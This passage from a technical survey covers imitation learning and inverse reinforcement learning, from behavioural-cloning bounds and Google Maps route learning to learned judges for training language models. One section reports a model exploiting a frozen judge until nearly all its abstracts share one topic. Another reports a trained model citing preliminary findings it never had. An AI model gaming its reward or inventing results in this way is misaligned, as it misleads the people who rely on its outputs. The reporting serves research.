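The older analysis counts mistakes per step, which doesn't show how they are spread across trajectories. A clone that errs in 1% of steps on 100-step trips may be wrong throughout 1% of the trips or wrong once in every trip. Foster and colleagues instead use the probability that the clone disagrees with the expert at any point in a trajectory. The two visit the same states until they first disagree, so this probability is the same whether the expert or the clone chooses the actions. Moving from the expert's states to the clone's, which multiplied the errors in the older analysis, therefore adds no error. One disagreement can lose at most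 R, and the logarithmic loss makes disagreements rare because it fits whole trajectories.

The number of candidate policies, |Π|, must not grow with H. This is usually true if the learner applies one rule at every step, as a neural network does. If it learns a separate rule for each step, log|Π| grows in proportion to H, and the dependence on H becomes quadratic again for tasks with a reward at every step.

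Foster and colleagues also prove a lower bound. When the reward at each step can be as high as 1, there are problems with two states and two candidate policies in which every learner loses reward on the order of H/n, even if it knows the dynamics and can query the expert as it goes. Planning doesn't help if the demonstrations miss the one situation that would reveal what the expert wants. For experts who choose at random, the error falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n.

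Foster and colleagues trained clones of neural-network experts on tasks of 50 to 500 steps. For a simulated two-legged walker, the clone's shortfall relative to the expert hardly depended on the length of the task, and for the Atari game BeamRider it shrank slightly as the task got longer. In a task that required closing brackets in the right order, the shortfall grew with the length of the sequence. They attribute this to the expert, which has to be more complex for longer sequences.

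Each clone had the same architecture as its expert, so some setting of its weights matches the expert exactly. Such a match isn't guaranteed with real demonstrators. If even the best available policy disagrees with the expert on a fixed share of steps, the loss can again grow with H times that share. Foster and colleagues expect that compounding errors occur in practice and that the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain them.

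### Which is simpler, the reward or the policy?

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that cloning with the logarithmic loss is equivalent to entropy-regularised IRL in which the candidate rewards are the logarithms of the candidate policies. The two approaches differ in the set of hypotheses from which the learner chooses. With d features, deterministic dynamics and an expert that fits the model, both have an error of order d/n.

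IRL is preferable when a few features describe the reward but the policy is hard to write down. Two costs, one for road cells and one for grass cells, are enough to describe the vehicle's preferences on every map of road and grass, while a policy that turns any map into a route has to do the work of a planner. Cloning is preferable when the policy is simple but the features can't describe a reward that explains it. For example, a driver who always takes the leftmost route follows a simple rule, but no costs for road and grass will explain that choice on every map.

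Swamy and colleagues give a similar explanation for the success of reward models in fine-tuning. On tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing one, the reward is simpler to learn than the policy, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Learning a reward first adds no information to the data, as they also argue, but it can still help by restricting the search.

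### Continuous actions

Foster and colleagues' result for deterministic experts depends on the learner matching the expert's actions exactly, which is possible when the expert picks from a short list of actions. A robot arm that copies joint torques is always slightly off, even at the first step, so its performance depends on whether these small errors grow. An error that grows by 10% per step is almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps.

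*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that such exponential growth can occur when the clone is a smooth policy with a simple form of randomness, even if the expert and the dynamics are smooth and stable. The demonstrations show little about how to correct small deviations, so a policy that fits them closely may still amplify those deviations. If the dynamics are unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid the problem.

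A learner that knows the dynamics can. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends Abbeel and Ng's argument to show that, apart from a small term for the entropy bonus, the learner's shortfall is at most

2 · (the largest error in the expert's estimated return under any candidate reward).

The errors in this bound do not compound from step to step, because the learner computes which states its own policy reaches. The guarantee requires the true reward to be among the candidates, and the error falls only in proportion to 1/√n.

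Roboticists have also found ways to reduce cloning's errors without replacing it. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) analyses two of them. In action chunking, the policy predicts several actions at once and executes them without observing the state in between, which gives it fewer chances to react badly to its own errors. In exploratory data collection, the demonstrations deliberately include disturbances, so the data show how the expert corrects them. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that cloning from human demonstrations has solved tasks on which the reinforcement learning methods in the same comparison failed. It attributes cloning's failures to gaps in the data and differences between training and use, rather than to supervised learning itself.

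### Copying and reward learning in language models

Language models allow a direct comparison, because supervised fine-tuning on expert answers is behavioural cloning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the next state is the text with that token added. The learner therefore knows the dynamics exactly, though optimising a reward still takes a lot of computation.

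Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, trained one model in two roles. As a critic, it is given an expert's answer and its own answer to the same question, and must identify the expert's or declare a tie. As a policy, it earns a reward when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's or declares a tie. The table shows accuracy on two kinds of math problem and, for poetry, how often a GPT-5 judge preferred the model's poem to the expert's.

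| Task and model size | Before training | Fine-tuning on answers | Learned critic | Training with an answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making 24 from four numbers, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| General mathematics, 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

The learned critic is clearly better in all three, but copying was at a disadvantage because the expert data contained answers without any reasoning. The fine-tuned model therefore learned to answer directly, while the model trained with the critic could reason first. On the number puzzle, the critic's advantage depends on the length of that reasoning. The model trained with the critic scored 33.1% with a limit of 256 tokens, below the fine-tuned model, and 61.3% with a limit of 4,096. The method also needs careful engineering. For general mathematics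 with the smallest model, accuracy fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as fine-tuning, when the critic was trained without a store of past answers.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used demonstrations that include the expert's reasoning, which makes for a fairer test of copying. They tested three models on school arithmetic, medical questions and a broad set of science questions. The learned reward beat fine-tuning on the demonstrations in seven of the nine combinations of model and subject. Its largest reported lead was on arithmetic, 85.8% against 70.1%, but a version that scored every token reached only 38.4% with the same model. On the science questions, one model did better with fine-tuning, 47.2% against 43.3%.

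The count of seven uses the best of three versions of the reward in each case, which favors the method. The method's critic also treats the model's own reasoning as a good example whenever the final answer matches the expert's. On questions with one right answer, this is close to having an answer checker. But the reward has uses that a cloned policy lacks. When Fanconi and colleagues used it to choose among 16 sampled answers, accuracy rose by up to 17.4 percentage points.

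Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, combine copying actions with a learned reward. They prove that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of inverse Q-learning, an IRL method, so a fine-tuned model already contains a reward for every token. They extract this reward by comparing the model with a baseline, then use it for further reinforcement learning, which consistently improved the fine-tuned models on tests of instruction following. Using the model's log-probabilities alone as the reward, with the usual entropy bonus, would only reproduce the fine-tuned policy, so the gain presumably depends on the baseline or on a different training objective.

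## Large state spaces and complex rewards

The route map has only three routes and two kinds of terrain, so every method takes a few lines of arithmetic. Larger problems take more computation, because most methods solve the forward problem again each time they adjust the reward, and each solution takes longer when there are more states. A reward with more parameters takes more demonstrations to determine, but a reward with too few can't represent what the expert cares about, however many demonstrations there are.

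### How much planning each approach needs

| Approach | Planning at each update of the reward | Planning after training |
|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeship learning | The best policy for the current weights | None, if the learner mixes the policies it has found |
| Maximum-margin planning | One lowest-cost route per demonstration | One route per new task |
| Maximum entropy | Soft values and expected visits over all plausible routes | One route or policy per new task |
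| Bayesian IRL (PolicyWalk) | A new best policy whenever the old one stops being optimal | The best policy for the mean reward |
| SCIRL, CSI and GenPQR | None | The best policy for the learned reward |
| Adversarial imitation | A few steps of policy improvement | None |

Abbeel and Ng's driving experiments took 30 rounds in a single MDP. Learning from routes takes far more planning, because each destination turns the map into a slightly different MDP. In experiments for *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Google researchers updated the reward 100 times per epoch, using eight routes each time, for 200 or 400 epochs. This required a total of 160,000 to 320,000 planning passes.

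Maximum-margin planning takes the least computation per pass because it needs only one route. But the Google researchers note that it lost favour to probabilistic methods because it handles noise in real data poorly.

Abbeel and Ng's bound on the number of demonstrations needed doesn't depend on the number of states, but it grows slightly faster than the number of features in the reward. For the largest reward in the Google Maps study, which has 360 million parameters, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion demonstrations for an error of 10% of the largest possible value. The study used 110 million. The bound is very pessimistic, as it was for small problems, but it shows why adding features increases the need for demonstrations.

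### Boosting new features into the cost function

Linear methods leave a hard job to the designer, who must find features in which the reward is linear. Bagnell and colleagues' extension of maximum-margin planning, MMPBoost, automates part of this job. It starts from the hinge loss, which on one map is the cost of the expert's route minus the loss-augmented cost of the planner's route. If each cell had its own adjustable cost, the derivative of the hinge loss with respect to that cost would be

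(expert's visits to the cell) − (planner's visits to the cell).

Lowering the loss therefore means raising the cost of cells that only the planner visits and lowering the cost of cells that only the expert visits. MMPBoost trains a classifier to predict from a cell's measurements whether its cost should go up or down. The classifier then applies to any map, whereas costs changed cell by cell would fit only the training map. The method is functional gradient descent, in which each round adds a function to the cost instead of changing a few weights. Each round has four steps.

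1. Fit weights to the current features by maximum-margin planning.
2. Find the planner's route under the loss-augmented costs.
3. Label the cells on the planner's route "raise" and those on the expert's route "lower", and train a simple classifier to predict the labels.
4. Add the classifier's output to the list of features, and return to the first step.

Suppose the learner's only input for each cell of the route map is its colour in a satellite image. With all costs at zero, the loss-augmented planner takes route G, so the 3 grass cells on that route get the label "raise" and the 6 road cells on the expert's route get the label "lower". A classifier can separate the two groups with a threshold on the amount of green, which gives the learner a feature for grass that nobody defined.

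Bagnell and colleagues used the method to navigate outdoor mobile robots and to plan the movements of legged robots. They report that it imitated the demonstrations better than the linear version did.

### Logical combinations of features

A linear reward also fails when the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, a driver may like to go fast but slow down near police cars. If the reward is w₁ for driving fast plus w₂ for being near the police, speeding up gains w₁ whether or not police are nearby, so no weights describe this driver. The reward needs another feature for driving fast near the police.

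*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) introduced FIRL, which builds such combinations. FIRL starts from a large collection of simple features and, by Levine and colleagues' description, joins those that matter to the expert's policy with a logical "and". They compared it with older methods on a simulated highway, using a "lawful" driver who didn't speed in the right lane and an "outlaw" who didn't speed near police cars. The table gives the results for the lawful driver.

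| Method | Actions mispredicted | Distance between feature expectations | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.41 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.31 |
| MMPBoost, started from one speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.41 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.07 |
| Maximum-margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.07 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.05 |
| Random reward | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.05 |

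FIRL is only about four percentage points better than maximum-margin planning when the two are judged by single actions. But the car trained by maximum-margin planning soon slows to the lowest speed and stays there, while FIRL's car drives almost as fast as the expert.

Boosting alone brought no improvement. Levine and colleagues explain that MMPBoost can't filter out the highway's many irrelevant features. Its classifiers compare only the expert's route with the planner's, and many irrelevant features will happen to differ between any two routes. FIRL instead fits its reward over the whole state space. Starting MMPBoost from a single relevant feature corrected the average speed but not the behaviour, since the lawful car sometimes sped in the right lane.

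Abbeel and Ng's method scores little better than a random reward, even on the distance it is designed to reduce. The videos of the policies show a new stretch of highway. If the scores were also measured there, the method's guarantee doesn't apply, because it covers only the environment of the demonstrations. The test also suits FIRL, since the experts' rules are themselves combinations of simple features.

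### Gaussian processes

FIRL assumes that the expert is optimal. Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, kept the nonlinear reward but adopted the maximum-entropy model of a noisy expert. Their method, GPIRL, treats the reward as an unknown smooth function. Before seeing any data, it assumes that the rewards of two states with feature lists x and x′ have the covariance

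k(x, x′) = β exp( −½ Σⱼ λⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)² ).

States with similar features therefore tend to have similar rewards. The number λⱼ sets how much feature j counts towards the similarity, and when λⱼ is zero the reward ignores that feature. GPIRL looks for the λs and the rewards at a set of reference points that together maximise

log-probability of the demonstrations + log-probability of the rewards under the smoothness assumption.

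It interpolates the reward everywhere else. Without the second term, the learner could fit the demonstrations well by giving every state its own reward, but Levine and colleagues point out that such a reward would have no structure to carry over to a new map.

The method was tested on a 32 by 32 grid scattered with coloured objects. A cell had a positive reward if it was within 3 cells of colour 1 and within 2 cells of colour 2, a negative reward if it was near colour 1 only, and zero reward otherwise. A linear reward with one feature for each colour can't reproduce this. The negative reward near colour 1 alone requires w₁ < 0, and the zero reward near colour 2 alone requires w₂ = 0. The reward near both colours would then be w₁ + w₂ < 0, but the true reward there is positive.

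With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, GPIRL learned rewards that produced policies as good as those planned with the true reward, on the original grid and on new ones. It did about as well when irrelevant colours were added, up to a total of 12 colours. Linear maximum entropy and FIRL improved with more data but still did worse than GPIRL. The demonstrations came from the same noisy model that GPIRL assumes, which gave it an advantage over FIRL. In a driving test with human demonstrations, Levine and colleagues found that GPIRL learned to penalise speeding near the police, which the older methods did not capture accurately.

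The drawback of GPIRL is its computing time. At every step, it inverts a matrix with one row per reference point, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of points. Using 128 reference points instead of all 1,024 cells of the grid cuts this work by a factor of 512, but GPIRL still has to do soft planning over all the states. The search can also stop at a solution that isn't the best one, so the researchers restart it several times.

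### Neural rewards

A neural network can take the place of the Gaussian process without any change to the maximum-entropy model. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) observes that the log-probability of the demonstrations is differentiable in the network's weights. By the chain rule, the gradient for a weight θ is

Σₛ (expert's visits to s − model's visits to s) · ∂r(s)/∂θ.

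For a linear reward, ∂r(s)/∂θ is a feature of s, so the formula gives the usual difference between the expert's feature expectations and the model's. For a network, backpropagation computes the derivatives. On grid maps, convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position, can learn spatial features such as "close to a wall" from the raw map. The method matched existing ones on a public benchmark and beat them on a new benchmark in which the features interacted in complicated ways.

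A neural network removes the limit on what the reward can express, and it is easier to scale than a Gaussian process because its size doesn't grow with the number of reference points. But the objective is no longer concave, and the learner still has to plan at every update to compute how often the model visits each state.

### Adversarial imitation

Adversarial imitation reduces the planning cost by never finishing it. It is easiest to understand as a larger version of the feature-matching game. *RAIL* (2017) writes apprenticeship learning as

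min over policies π of the max over costs c of [ E_π(c) − E_expert(c) − H(π) ],

where E_π(c) is the policy's expected total cost and H(π) is its entropy. An opponent looks for a cost function under which the learner does worse than the expert, and the learner looks for a policy that leaves the opponent no such function. Without the entropy term, and with only linear costs whose weights have length at most 1, this is Abbeel and Ng's problem.

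Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, let the opponent choose almost any function of states and actions, with a penalty that turns its task into classification. Their method, GAIL, trains a neural network D, the discriminator, to estimate the probability that a state and action came from the learner and not the expert. In the notation of the survey *Imitation Learning* (2021), the discriminator maximises

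E_π[ log D(s, a) ] + E_expert[ log(1 − D(s, a)) ],

and the learner treats log D(s, a) as a cost. Training alternates between the two. The learner acts for a while, the discriminator takes one gradient step on the new data, and the policy takes one limited step towards lower cost. Neither side waits for the other to finish, and no step needs a model of the dynamics. Ho and Ermon report large gains over earlier model-free methods on complex behaviour in high-dimensional environments. In exchange, the learner needs a great deal of practice in the environment or a simulator.

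If a choice makes up a share p of the learner's behaviour and a share q of the expert's, the discriminator's best value of D for that choice is p/(p + q). Suppose that on the route map the expert takes R, M and G on 90, 5 and 5 trips out of 100, and the learner starts by choosing each a third of the time. D is then 0.27 for R and 0.87 for M and G. The cost, log D, is −1.31 for R and −0.14 for M and G, so the learner shifts towards R.

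When the learner's choices match the expert's, D is one half for every route, so all the costs are equal and can't be used for planning on another map. GAIL therefore produces a policy but no usable reward. A later method by Fu and others, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), builds the learner's own action probabilities into the discriminator so that a usable reward remains at the end of training.

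A more powerful opponent also forces the learner to match the expert more closely. With two features, the learner only has to match the expert's average numbers of road and grass cells, but if the opponent can single out any state and action, the learner has to reproduce all of the expert's behaviour, including the ten detours.

### Two hundred million road segments

Google Maps is the largest published real-world application of inverse reinforcement learning. Its road network has about 200 million states, one per road segment, and the demonstrations are 110 million trips by users following navigation.

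The scale is a practical reason to learn a reward instead of a policy. A policy for a road network must specify where to turn for every possible destination, so a table covering all destinations would have 200 million times as many entries as a table for one. A reward doesn't depend on the destination, so Google can compute it once for every link between segments, store it, and answer each request with a fast route search.

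To reduce the computation needed for planning, the researchers divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each. They merged segments that have only one exit with the segment that follows and split up the most complicated junctions. Together, these two changes made training 2.7 times as fast with almost no effect on the routes. They also started soft planning from the values of the best routes, which Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard route search, finds with little computation. On the route map with the true costs, the best route's value of −6 is close to the exact soft value of −5.9. On the road network, starting from these values made maximum-entropy training 16% faster.

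Their new algorithm, receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP), models a driver who weighs all possible routes for the next H segments and then follows the best route from there. The learner does the compute-heavy soft planning for only H steps and uses Dijkstra's algorithm for the rest. With H = 0, RHIP is the same as maximum-margin planning except for the margin. With H = 1 it is the Bayesian model of actions, and with no limit on H it is maximum entropy. The best setting was H = 10, which trained 70% faster than maximum entropy and predicted slightly better. The researchers suggest that real drivers may also look closely at the next stretch of road and only roughly at the rest.

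The first comparison of the methods covered nine test cities. The table shows the percentage of car trips for which the suggested route exactly matched the one driven. Always suggesting the fastest route scored 40.3%, and adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.7%.

| Reward (parameters worldwide) | Maximum-margin planning | Bayesian | Maximum entropy | RHIP |
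|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (3,900) | 42.4% | 45.2% | 45.2% | 45.5% |
| Neural network (144,000) | 42.4% | 46.2% | 45.4% | 46.3% |
| One parameter per link (360 million) | 48.5% | 49.0% | 49.2% | 49.3% |
| Network plus one parameter per link | 46.8% | 49.9% | 50.1% | 50.3% |

The type of reward mattered more than the algorithm. RHIP improved by 4.8 percentage points when it used the largest reward instead of a linear one, but with the largest reward it led maximum entropy by 0.2 points. The researchers call that lead statistically significant, but they used a p-value threshold of 0.122, far looser than the usual 0.05. RHIP's speed is a better reason to prefer it.

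Training the worldwide model took 1.4 years of GPU time. The model raised the share of suggested car routes that exactly matched the driven route from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. The average overlap between suggested and driven routes rose less, from 69% to 72%. Google Research's *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* reports a gain of 16–24% in the "global route match rate". The 24% figure is for mopeds and scooters and comes only from the test cities, because the researchers had no worldwide data for two-wheelers.

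Much of the gain from the 360 million parameters seems to come from correcting errors in the map data. In Nottingham, the database marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, so the planner sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The learned parameter for that road cancels the penalty for private roads. This improves the suggested routes, but it can't be used to infer what drivers prefer elsewhere.

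### Learning a reward without the loop

Fast planners exist for road networks but not for robot arms with continuous movements, so the repeated forward problem is harder to avoid for robot arms. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes this problem with an approach related to GenPQR's. The method first trains a diffusion policy, a form of behavioural cloning that starts from a random action and removes the noise step by step. To remove the noise, the policy learns in which direction an action must change to become one the expert is more likely to take.

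In the maximum-entropy model, log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and V(s) doesn't depend on the action. The slopes with respect to the action are therefore equal:

∇ₐ log π(a | s) = ∇ₐ Q(s, a).

The diffusion policy supplies the left side, so the learner can fit a network Q to these slopes without planning. It then estimates V from Q and computes the reward as Q(s, a) − γV(s′), where s′ is the next state. Each stage runs once on recorded data, which must include some behaviour from a simple reference policy as well as the expert's.

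The slopes determine Q only up to an added function of the state, b(s). Adding b(s) changes the reward by potential shaping. Chen and colleagues choose the b that keeps the implied rewards small and gives states where the task has ended a value of zero. In theory, this choice shouldn't affect the best policy on the same task. In their experiments, leaving out the correction made the results consistently worse, presumably because a network has trouble fitting a reward with arbitrary jumps between states. CSI had the same difficulty with its regression.

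On six simulated tasks, including mazes and robot manipulation, the method learned a reward 1.7 to 3.2 times as fast as the fastest of eight other methods.

| Task | Loop-free method, hours | Fastest other method, hours |
|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 0.43 | 1.38 |
| Large maze | 1.80 | 3.05 |
| Kitchen robot | 1.87 | 3.33 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 1.71 | 3.79 |

The learned rewards also had the highest average correlation with the true ones, 0.77 against 0.69 for the next best. However, the method returns only a reward, whereas several of the others train a policy as they learn the reward. The reported times seem to leave out the reinforcement learning needed to turn the reward into a policy. The method also needs dense demonstrations, because it learns the slopes only near the expert's actions, and its results declined when Chen and colleagues removed half or three quarters of the data.

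### Judges as rewards for language models

A language model has a very large state space because each state is an entire text. No planner can search them all, so learners sample answers and improve the policy gradually, as in adversarial imitation.

The principle is still that of feature matching. Cai and colleagues derive the update for a reward with parameters θ, up to a constant, as

(average of ∇r over expert answers) − (average of ∇r over the model's answers).

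With a linear reward, this is the difference in feature expectations that Abbeel and Ng's projection method used as the reward weights. In practice, Cai and colleagues get the reward from the same language model acting as a critic, and the critic's ability matters. When they stopped it from reasoning before giving a verdict, the trained model's accuracy on general mathematics fell from 41.3% to 35.9%.

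Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, separate the judge from the model it trains so that they can vary the judge's size. Given a question and an answer, the judge estimates the probability that the answer comes from the reference set. That probability is the model's only reward. The judge is not given the model's reasoning, and the reference answers contain no reasoning. The table shows accuracy on three tasks, with the judge's size in brackets. The tasks have known answers, which the researchers used only for scoring.

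| Task | Fine-tuning on answers | Smaller judge | Larger judge | Training with an answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.5% | 86.1% (0.6 billion) | 94.9% (4 billion) | 93.8% |
| Writing code that reaches a target number | 44.9% | 71.8% (1.7 billion) | 87.8% (32 billion) | 85.8% |
| Finding a molecule's formula | 94.5% | 77.3% (8 billion) | 81.6% (32 billion) | 67.9% |

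Larger judges gave better results, and the largest did at least as well as an answer checker. One reason may be that a checker gives no guidance when all the sampled answers to a question are wrong, while a judge can still score some of them higher than others. On the first two tasks, the judge's scores rose as answers came closer to the truth. The comparison isn't quite even, because the runs with a judge lasted longer than those with a checker. Copying clearly worked best on the molecules, where the answer apparently needs little reasoning.

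The researchers also tested what happens when the reward stays fixed. They asked a model to write a research abstract without naming a field, and used only biomedical abstracts as references. With a judge that kept training, the model learned to write biomedical abstracts on varied subjects. They then replaced that judge with a frozen model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was told the field and compared each generated abstract with a real one. The reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. Only the first judge had trained on the reference abstracts, so freezing may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result shows how a learner can exploit a fixed reward where no demonstration constrains it.

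This kind of judge rewards resemblance to the references, which isn't the same as quality. In the hardest test, a model trained this way wrote abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health from the title alone. Biomedical researchers who saw a real and a generated abstract side by side mistook the generated one for the real one in 55% of cases, slightly more than chance. They made the same mistake in 21% to 37% of cases with abstracts by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, all released in the summer of 2026. The trained model's abstracts cite preliminary findings, as real proposals do, but the model had no findings to report. Training the 32-billion-parameter model also used a judge with 235 billion parameters, and the model's performance rose and fell during training.

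A learned reward for text has uses besides training. Fanconi and colleagues use theirs to find the steps where a model's reasoning goes wrong, without labels for the steps.

### Is a richer reward always better?

The highway, road network and judges examples all seem to support using richer rewards. But a richer class of rewards contains more rewards that fit the same demonstrations, and these can differ outside the demonstrations.

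Adding one feature to the route map can make the cost of grass harder to determine. Suppose all the grass on the first map lies near trees, and the designer adds a feature for nearness to trees, with a cost of c per cell. A grass cell there costs b + c, so the expert's choice of R shows only that b + c is at least 2a. In the field, the expert crosses 3 cells of open grass instead of following 12 cells of road, which shows that b is at most 4a. With two features, these demonstrations put the cost of grass between two and four times the cost of road, but the third feature widens that range to between zero and four times, because the expert may have chosen R to avoid the trees.

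More trips on the first map don't help. From the 90, 5 and 5 trips, maximum entropy learns a cost of 0.96 for road and a total of 2.89 for grass near trees. Gradient ascent from zero splits this total equally, with 1.44 for the grass and 1.44 for the trees. If the vehicle then has to choose between 5 cells of road and 2 cells of open grass, it crosses the grass, at a learned cost of 2.9 against 4.8. The expert would take the road, at a true cost of 5 against 6, and so would a vehicle with the simpler two-feature reward. The extra feature does no harm on the first map, so a test there wouldn't reveal the problem. A demonstration that included a close choice involving grass without trees would reveal it.

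In one case in the Google Maps results, a richer reward did worse even on familiar roads. With maximum-margin planning, adding a neural network to the per-link parameters lowered exact matches from 48.5% to 46.8%. The larger class includes every per-link reward, so its best member fits the training data at least as well. The drop must therefore come from overfitting or from training that stopped at a poor solution. Under maximum entropy, per-link rewards alone matched more routes than the linear reward, but the average log-probability of the driven routes fell from −4.4 to −26.7 because the model gave far too little probability to the driven route when it predicted a different one.

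The largest reward cannot transfer to a new region because it has parameters for individual road links. A parameter for a link in Nottingham has no meaning in Manila, so the researchers could not train the reward in one region and use it worldwide. Even without those parameters, they expect a reward from one region to lose accuracy in another. Google can accept this because it has trips from nearly everywhere and uses the reward on the same roads it was trained on. A robot that must work in a building it has never seen needs a reward based on features that the new building shares with those it was trained in.

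The larger judges did not have this problem, probably because their training data kept growing. Each time the model produced a new kind of answer that scored well, examples of it labelled as generated were added to the judge's training data, which ruled out the rewards that favoured it. A fixed set of demonstrations can't rule out rewards in this way. Adversarial training thus makes a rich reward safer to use while training continues, but it doesn't show that the final judge would be a good reward for a new model or a new task.

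A reward can also express complicated rules and still be short. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the reward as a computer program. An evolutionary search keeps and modifies the programs that best explain the expert's trajectories. The method learned accurate rewards for simulated robots, grid puzzles and tasks on Android phones, and agents trained on those rewards performed well. A program can combine conditions, as FIRL does, and a designer can read it. For example, a designer who found a penalty for trees in the vehicle's program could ask whether the expert minds trees or only grass.

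Returning the whole feasible set of rewards would make such ambiguities explicit without anyone having to read the reward, but so far this works only for small problems. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* averages over the set. It leaves large and continuous state spaces to future work and says they will probably need further assumptions about structure.
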